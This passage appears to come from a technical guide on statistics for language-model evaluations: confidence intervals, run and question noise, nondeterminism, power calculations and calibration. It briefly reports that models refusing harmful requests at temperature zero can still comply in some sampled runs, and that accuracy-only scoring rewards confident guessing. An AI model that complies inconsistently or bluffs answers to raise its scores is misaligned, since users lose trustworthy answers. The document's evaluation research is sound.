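In one example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. *HiBayES* puts the overall performance midway between the two fields, with an interval wide enough to span both. An evaluator could get the same midpoint by averaging the two scores. The interval is more informative, because *HiBayES* treats coding and reasoning as a sample of possible fields, and the width reflects how little an evaluator can infer about a third field from two. With only two fields, though, the width also depends heavily on the assumptions the evaluator chose at the start.

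*HiBayES* also compares statistical models by how well they are expected to predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues applied this to GAIA, with ten runs per task. Most tasks had either all successful runs or all failed runs, much as they do for System B. A standard binomial model fitted these results poorly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and lets those rates cluster near 0% and 100%, fitted them much better.

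Other tests show the same pattern. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), where AI systems search for known software vulnerabilities, the beta-binomial model predicted left-out results far better than the binomial one. Letting some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others did not improve the predictions further. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, found that the beta-binomial version barely changed the ranking of agents on AIME 2025 and on the agent test Toolathlon, but that standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A model with the wrong assumptions can therefore rank systems correctly and still give error bars that are too small.

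In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies completely inside the other's. This is unsafe because testing a system on too few questions gives a wide interval that can contain many others. For example, a system that got three of five questions right would have a 95% interval from about 22% to 88% under a uniform prior, so it would count as equivalent to almost any system measured precisely at between 30% and 80%.

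### The dispute over small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the simple formulas for a different reason, the small size of many tests. Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept these intervals for tests with thousands of questions but argue that they fail below a few hundred. Many demanding tests are that small. One AIME paper has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions.

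If a system gets ten questions out of ten right, the ordinary standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a system with a true success rate of 74% would also get all ten right about once in 20 tests.

A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a more sensible answer. After ten successes in ten, the probability that the true rate is below x is x^11. Setting this probability to 2.5% and 97.5% gives a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.00.

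The Wilson interval gives almost the same result without a prior. The ordinary formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, whereas Wilson's calculates it separately for each possible true rate. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and a score of 100% would be only about one standard error away, so the interval includes 90%. It extends down to 72%, the true rate at which a score of 100% is 1.96 standard errors away.

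Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on 80,000 simulated tests. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as they should at every size. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should across test sizes.

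The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates, and the shortfall is much larger for very good systems. A system with a true rate of 98% has a 13% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions, and whenever that happens, the ordinary interval excludes the true rate. Leading models now often score in this range on easier tests.

The simulation also somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew rates from a uniform distribution, which matches the method's uniform prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the method's coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the ordinary intervals. Their prior also does less harm than the one in Hariri and colleagues' Bayesian score, because it applies once to the overall accuracy instead of separately to every question. For a system with 80 successes on 100 questions, it moves the estimate only from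 80% to 79.4%.

The ordinary formula works when its assumptions hold, and Miller does specify that it needs a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree, but argue that nobody can say in advance exactly how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Their argument is convincing for a single score. For 412 correct answers out of 500, the ordinary interval runs from 79.1% to 85.7% and the Wilson interval from 78.8% to 85.5%, so switching makes little difference. But neither interval corrects for questions that share a source or come from the wrong population.

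### Choosing between simple and model-based estimates

A method can produce a narrower interval by understating the uncertainty, so narrowness alone is not evidence that the method is better. To compare methods, an evaluator could pick 50 questions at random from a large test and use each method to predict the score on the rest. After many repetitions, the best method is the one with the narrowest prediction intervals among those whose intervals contain the observed score about 95% of the time.

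The two sets of questions must not share sources, or the check will be too easy. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates within each difficulty level, but most of the original questions in the first set also appeared in the second, in an easier or harder version. Qiu had to repeat the analysis with no original question in both sets.

Results of this kind already favour models for some purposes. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used a model of question difficulty to choose the most informative questions for each system during its training. On MMLU, its scores were more valid and fluctuated less than scores from random samples with fifty times as many questions. Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a model of earlier systems' results to choose questions, then correcting for that selection so that the interval stays valid on large samples. Their intervals were as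 narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions. A poor model should mainly waste questions under this design, but it can also make the interval wrong in a fully model-based estimate.

A mixed model adds little to the average and a Wilson interval when one system answers hundreds of unrelated questions. It is more useful when many systems share a test or when each topic has few results, provided that the evaluator publishes the assumptions and the results of the check.

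## How much scores vary, and whether to add runs or questions

An evaluator who wants a smaller error bar can add questions to a test or run the existing ones again. The better choice depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions and how much from the runs. Researchers have measured both on several tests, and the results lead to different advice for scoring one system and for comparing two.

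### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise directly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve combinations went through the full test ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average of each combination's ten scores and their standard deviation in points.

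| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

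The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. That spread is enough to mislead a developer who tests an agent once before a change and once after it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per pass, a change that has no effect will appear to raise the score by at least two points about one time in six.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, as they are for System A, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Devstral-2 was steadier in nano-agent, with an average of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

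The choice of scaffold changed scores far more than chance did. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. Part of that gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. Extra runs cannot average out this effect, because every run uses the same scaffold.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Repeated runs at temperature zero should in theory be identical, but in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues their scores varied at least as much as those of runs at the recommended temperature. Lowering the temperature only made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

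This happens because computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

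Rounding makes results vary only when the order of the additions changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order changes mainly because a server processes requests from many users together in batches, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that the calculations used to generate text generally don't depend on this.

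Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower, though the lab had not tried hard to optimise it. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Later work has built on the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running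 models. An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers can use such a mode only if the company offers it.

### What deterministic output leaves uncertain

Deterministic software makes a score repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. If an evaluator fixes the random seed and runs System A repeatedly on the same 100 questions, the score will be the same every time, perhaps 76%. That score is still a single draw with a standard error of 4 points, but rerunning the test will no longer reveal that uncertainty.

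Setting the temperature to zero creates a different problem because it changes the system. If a model gives the right word a probability of 80% on every true/false question, it will average 80% at a temperature of one and score 100% at zero. A user who runs the model at its normal temperature would learn little from the 100% score.

Miller adds that a lower temperature can turn variation between runs into variation between questions. In one of his examples, a model answers each true/false question with a single token. At a temperature of one, its success rates across questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. In another example, the rates start out spread evenly from one third to 1.

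| Success rates at temperature one | Temperature | Average score | Variance across questions | Variance from run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | One | 50% | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| | Zero | 50% | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1 | One | 66.7% | 1/27 | 5/27 |
| | Zero | 75% | 3/16 | 0 |

In the first example, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature from one to zero doesn't help an evaluator who runs each question once. It hurts an evaluator who runs each question several times, because repeated runs reduce the variance at a temperature of one but not at zero. In the second example, the average score rises by more than eight points and the variance across questions becomes five times as large.

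Changing the temperature can change both the main source of noise and the average score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared results at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. When Bjarnason and colleagues set DeepSWE-preview's temperature to zero, its average score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

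*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against determinism. In their view, a language model is a probability distribution over answers, so judging it by one fixed answer hides what it can do and how it can fail. They distinguish between getting identical text every time, the same distribution of answers, and answers with the same meaning, and they consider the last two better goals for most uses. They also make a strong safety argument that a model can refuse a harmful request at temperature zero and still comply in a small share of ordinary runs, as Angell and colleagues found on a large scale.

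Joshi and colleagues' experiment on robustness is less convincing. They tested 17 models on four language tasks and on reworded versions of them, then divided accuracy on the reworded versions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with a single answer at temperature zero, and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten random answers. But this compares ten answers with one, so voting may account for the whole improvement. An evaluator can also use voting with deterministic software, by running it with ten different seeds to get ten different answers.

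The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and for checking that an update has changed nothing. To measure a success rate, an evaluator needs enough answers drawn from a distribution that stays the same from day to day.

### Wording and computing resources

Repeated runs don't reveal variation from anything that stays fixed throughout a test, such as the wording and layout of the instructions. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on three benchmarks, using many versions of each prompt that kept the same meaning but changed details such as phrasing, spacing or the labels on multiple-choice answers. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could have supported a different ranking by choosing which version to use.

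Lior and colleagues also propose a way to decide how many versions to test. The evaluator first runs a cheap model on 100 versions and treats the result as the truth, then draws smaller sets of different sizes from the 100. They suggest choosing the smallest size for which the average and variance are within 0.01 of the full set's values at least 90% of the time. The resulting number depends on both the model and the benchmark. A small Llama model needed more versions than a larger one, which suggests that a cheap model can provide a safe upper limit.

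The method underestimates how many versions an evaluator needs, because a subset drawn from 100 versions must agree more closely with the full 100 as the subset grows. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across versions. To get within one point of the true average 90% of the time, an evaluator needs about 68 versions. Treating the 100 versions as the whole population would give about 40.

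If all questions share one set of instructions, an unlucky phrasing can lower every score, and adding questions will not correct it. An evaluator who plans five runs per question can use a different version of the instructions for each run. Averaging the runs then reduces the effects of both wording and chance, without any extra runs.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

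Crashes explain only part of the difference. Under the strict limit, a brief spike in memory use could end a run, and technical errors affected 5.8% of attempts. At three times the recommended memory, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of software packages, which worked only under a generous limit. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

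The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each run ten times. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such tests until they know the setups match. That seems right for scores from different organisations, but when one evaluator tests both systems on the same machines, much of the effect cancels out. A tight memory limit will still favour the system that uses less memory.

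Test designers can reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its tasks' resources and now gives agents eight hours per task. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Single scores and comparisons

Two studies seem to disagree about the value of repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five about 80% of the time. Repeated runs therefore added little. The study measures the limit with a "variance ceiling", the ratio between the variance of a score with one run per question and with unlimited runs:

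variance ceiling = 1 + run-to-run variance / variance across questions

This ratio is 1 for System B, which gains nothing from repeated runs, and infinite for System A. For the models in the study, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Even unlimited runs would therefore shrink the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

Wang reached almost the opposite conclusion from more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than question noise, so averaging over repeated runs made comparisons much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems:

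| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Both studies can be right, because a paired comparison cancels much of the question noise but none of the run noise. The run noise in one model's scores is independent of the run noise in the other's, so their variances add.

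For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, run-to-run variance is 0.34 times the variance across questions, so repeats can remove at most 25% of the variance of its score. Repeats can help more when an evaluator compares two such models whose success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9. If each model's question variance is 1, the question variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.2, and the run-to-run variance is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. Repeats can then remove at most 0.68 / 0.88 = 77% of the variance of the difference.

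Averaging helps most when comparing two versions of the same model. Wang analysed two coding agents, still in training, whose question noise was about a sixth of their run noise. With one run per task, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, too little to be significant. Averaging over five successive versions of each agent raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the overall scores. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is, on many tests, about the same as the ordinary standard error of a single score. On a test of 500 questions where both systems average about 34%, this standard error is 2.1 points, so a gap needs to exceed about 4 points to be significant. The shortcut assumes that both systems answered the same questions under similar conditions.

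On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, paired differences are noisier than the rule predicts. CRUXEval showed that low temperatures reduce the share of noise that comes from run-to-run variation. Wang's data come entirely from tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the analysis does not adjust for related questions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The trade-off between runs and questions follows from the formula for the variance of a score. With N questions and K runs of each,

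variance of the score = V_question / N + V_run / (N × K)

where V_question is the variance of the success rates across questions and V_run is the average variance from run to run. If an evaluator can afford T runs in total, N × K equals T, and the formula becomes

variance of the score = (K × V_question + V_run) / T

For a fixed total number of runs, running each question more times can only increase the variance of the average score. An evaluator who wants to estimate a general skill should therefore use as many different questions as possible and run each one once.

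The table shows standard errors for 400 runs divided in different ways. The third column uses Miller's example of success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last column compares two systems of that kind, with 400 runs each and a correlation of 0.9 between their success rates.

| Questions × runs | System A | Evenly spread rates | System B | Difference between two similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
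| 400 × 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 200 × 2 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 × 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 40 × 10 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |

Even in a paired comparison, adding new questions is never worse than repeating old ones. But when the systems are similar, the advantage of new questions is small. Running 100 questions four times instead of 400 questions once raises the error by about 40% for a single score but by only 7% for the comparison.

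The rule also assumes that new questions cost nothing beyond the runs. In practice, someone has to write and check them, and an old question may have leaked into training data. If a new question costs c times as much as a run, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

K = √(c × V_run / V_question)

Zhou and colleagues put the ratio of the two variances at 0.28 for their programming problems. At that ratio, if a question costs 100 times as much as a run, it is worth running each question about five times. They conclude that repeat runs are worthwhile when a question costs more than about 3.5 runs, but their formula allows fractional numbers of runs. With whole runs, running every question a second time is worthwhile only when a question costs more than about seven runs.

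When nobody can add questions to a test, the evaluator should run every question once before running any twice, and then use the remaining runs for repeats.

Repeats are essential for pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency, which depend on the results of several runs of each question. Repeats are also the only way to make an estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise once every question has been run.

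### A power calculation

A power calculation determines in advance how much testing a comparison needs. It should start from the smallest gap that would matter in practice, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full passes each agent needs, with the same rates of false alarms (5%) and detection (80%) as in Miller's example:

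passes per agent = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation of one pass)² / gap²

The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes for each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Halving the gain to be detected always quadruples the number of passes needed.

These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the test, since the calculation includes run noise but not question noise. Miller's formula includes both:

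questions needed = 7.85 × (question variance of the difference + run variance of the difference / K) / gap²

In R2E-Gym, for example, DeepSWE-preview's results have a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which corresponds to a V_run of about 0.113. The average score is 34.4%, so the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, which leaves about 0.113 for V_question. If an evaluator compares this agent with a similar one and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference in their scores has a question variance of about 0.023 and a run variance of 0.225.

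| What the evaluator wants to show | Tasks | Runs of each task, per agent | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2-point gain on these 500 tasks | 500 | 9 | 4,500 |
| A 1-point gain on these 500 tasks | 500 | 36 | 18,000 |
| A 2-point gain on tasks of this kind | 500 | about 80 | about 40,000 |
| | about 4,900 | 1 | about 4,900 |
| A 1-point gain on tasks of this kind | 500 | no number is enough | |
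| | about 19,400 | 1 | about 19,400 |

Nine passes can therefore show that an agent has improved by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it has become better at repairing software in general. Showing a 2-point general improvement with the same 500 tasks takes about nine times as many runs. Showing a 1-point general improvement takes about 1,800 tasks, even with unlimited runs. These results are sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.9. At 0.85, no number of runs on 500 tasks would reliably detect even a 2-point general improvement. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although they come from only 12 code repositories.

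The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, has published a guide to automated tests of language models. *Best Practice* recommends running each question several times, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the answers vary, and using a power calculation to choose the number of questions. It sets no minimum for runs or questions, leaving both numbers to the evaluator. It also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero. The guide mostly leaves tests of agents to other documents.

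The guide also recommends setting aside 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and using the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, so that prompts aren't tuned on the questions that produce it. On a test of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, which roughly doubles the standard error. The guide notes that a large test can use a smaller share for tuning. With a small test, an evaluator could tune on questions from another source and keep the whole test for the final score.

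### When to stop

An evaluator can estimate V_run and V_question for a power calculation from a small pilot. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per question. When they estimated the variance ceiling from a pilot on half of their problems and checked it on the other half, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.16, because most of what remained came from how the problems were split.

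The evaluator should calculate run noise from the results on each question, not from the passes' overall scores. Wang simulated five passes through 100 questions, each of which the system answers correctly half the time. Estimating the variance from the five overall scores typically gives an error of about 70%. Calculating the variance of the five results for each question and then averaging those variances reduces the error to about 3% with the same data.

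After the pilot, the safest plan is to fix the number of runs and complete them all. Checking the results after every pass and stopping as soon as one system has a significant lead produces false winners, because each check is another chance for noise to look like a significant lead. If two systems are equally good, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each pass will declare a winner about 14% of the time with five passes and about 19% with ten.

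An evaluator who may want to stop early can use a stricter significance threshold at every check. With five planned checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The evaluator can instead continue until the error bar narrows to a width chosen in advance. This rule is much safer than waiting for a significant lead because it does not depend on which system is ahead.

The same rule should apply to every question. Rerunning only the failures and keeping any success would raise System A's score from 80% to 96%, which is its pass@2.

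## Whether confidence matches the rate of success

A system that fails 20% of the time is far more useful if its confidence scores show which answers to distrust. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests and its staff have time to check 200 of the answers. If they pick answers at random, they will catch about 40 of the 200 failures. If the wrong answers have the lowest confidence scores, the staff can check those first and catch all 200.

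The average success rate, pass@k and pass^k do not reflect this difference, which is one reason some evaluators want several measures. Good confidence scores would also remove the main practical objection to pass@k, because a user could pick out the successful attempt without a separate check.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with results in groups. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and calculates

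ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a system gives half of its answers a confidence of 90% but only 70% of them are correct, those answers add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected calibration error.

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports 50% gets 0.25.

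AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs of one success and one failure

A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so a system that always reports the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

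The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the chance of success is p and the system reports c, the expected Brier score is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term is zero only when c equals p. The plain distance |c − outcome| is not a proper scoring rule. With an 80% chance of success, an honest report of 80% has an expected distance of 0.32, while an exaggerated report of 100% has an expected distance of only 0.20.

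The second term, p × (1 − p), is the run-to-run variance. It is also the minimum Brier score, which is 0.16 for System A and 0 for System B.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A or B, always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| System A or B, always 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| System B, 100% on the questions it can answer and 0% on the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System A, 100% on a random 80% of questions and 0% on the rest | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

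A constant 80% is perfectly calibrated for both systems but gives the company's staff no help in choosing which answers to check. System B could do much better by recognising the questions it cannot answer. System A cannot, because its failures are pure chance. (This limit applies to confidence based on the question alone. Someone who examines the finished answer, for instance by running the code, may be able to tell a good run from a bad one.)

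Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare. A system that is right 5% of the time and always reports 5% scores about 0.05, which looks far better than System A's 0.16. It is fairer to compare each system's score with the score it would get by always reporting its average success rate. If that rate is p, the baseline score is p × (1 − p). System A can at best match its baseline, while System B can reach a score of 0.

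### Why a low calibration error can mislead

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system gives half of its answers a confidence of 76% and gets 66% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 84% and gets 94% of them right. With ten equal-width bins, the two halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 10 points. With four, both halves fall into the bin from 75% to 100%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

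Small samples also inflate ECE. Chance makes the success rate in each bin too high or too low, and because the formula takes absolute values, these gaps add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated system whose answers are spread evenly over confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% has a true ECE of zero, but its measured ECE would average about 10 percentage points on 100 answers, 3 on 1,000 and 1 on 10,000.

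An evaluator can reduce the first problem by putting equal numbers of answers in each bin and reporting the result for several numbers of bins. To address the second, the evaluator can square the gaps and subtract the part due to chance, which is about s × (1 − s) / (n − 1) for a bin with n answers and an observed success rate s. Alternatively, the evaluator can simulate results in which every stated confidence is exactly right, then check whether the real ECE is larger than the simulated ones.

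Neither remedy helps when a system is well calibrated on average but its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, as when it reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right. Calibration and discrimination can also improve at different rates, as they did in the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, so an evaluator needs to report AUROC or the Brier score as well as calibration.

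### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one with each answer, as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, does. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported calibration errors of 81% to 93% for models with accuracies of 3% to 14%. A few months later, in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

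The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page now shows calibration errors of 20% to 57% for nine of the top ten models and none for the other. These errors are root mean squares, which give large gaps more weight than ECE does. The last column of the table shows the confidence that would produce roughly the same error if a model reported it for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
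|---|---|---|---|
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Twentieth | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |

Much of the improvement in calibration since early 2025 could come from higher accuracy alone. If a model always reports 94% confidence, its calibration error falls by one point for every point of accuracy it gains. The leading model's calibration error is about what always reporting 94% would produce. The second and twentieth models' errors are better evidence that confidence scores have improved. The twentieth is less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but much better calibrated.

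The test also makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Human reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had already failed to answer it correctly, which selects questions on which models are confidently wrong. Newer models were not used in the filtering, which may explain some of their lower errors. Mistakes in an answer key also make models look overconfident, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the flawed airline tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability they highlighted.

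### Word probabilities and agreement between runs

A second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. These tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later training can worsen their calibration. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fine-tuning often sharpens the probabilities, concentrating them on fewer words, and training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Like lowering the temperature, sharpening makes a model look more certain without adding knowledge.

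Word probabilities reflect wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between several phrasings of the same correct answer, so its confidence in each one looks low. Choosing among Codex's attempts by word probability worked far less well than choosing by test results.

The third method is to run the question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer counted, and otherwise the model abstained. The published scores imply these approximate results:

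| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of remaining answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 37% |

The method removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. But between an eighth and more than a third of the remaining answers were wrong, because answers can be consistent without being true.

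*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where the method works and one where it fails. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, a DeepSeek model gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement shows that it was guessing. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. Asking more times and taking the most common answer would not have corrected the error.

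Agreement between runs works for System A because its failures are random. If nine runs give one answer and the tenth gives another, the tenth is almost certainly wrong. Agreement fails for System B if it repeats the same wrong answer each time, since agreement would then be perfect on every question and the AUROC would be 0.5. Measuring agreement also multiplies the compute by the number of runs, while asking the system for its confidence adds almost no compute.

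### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that tests encourage false confidence. Their 2025 paper traces the problem to pretraining, where a model cannot learn arbitrary facts that appear too rarely. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It could avoid most of these errors by answering "I don't know", but when tests measure accuracy, that answer scores zero, the same as a wrong one. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score.

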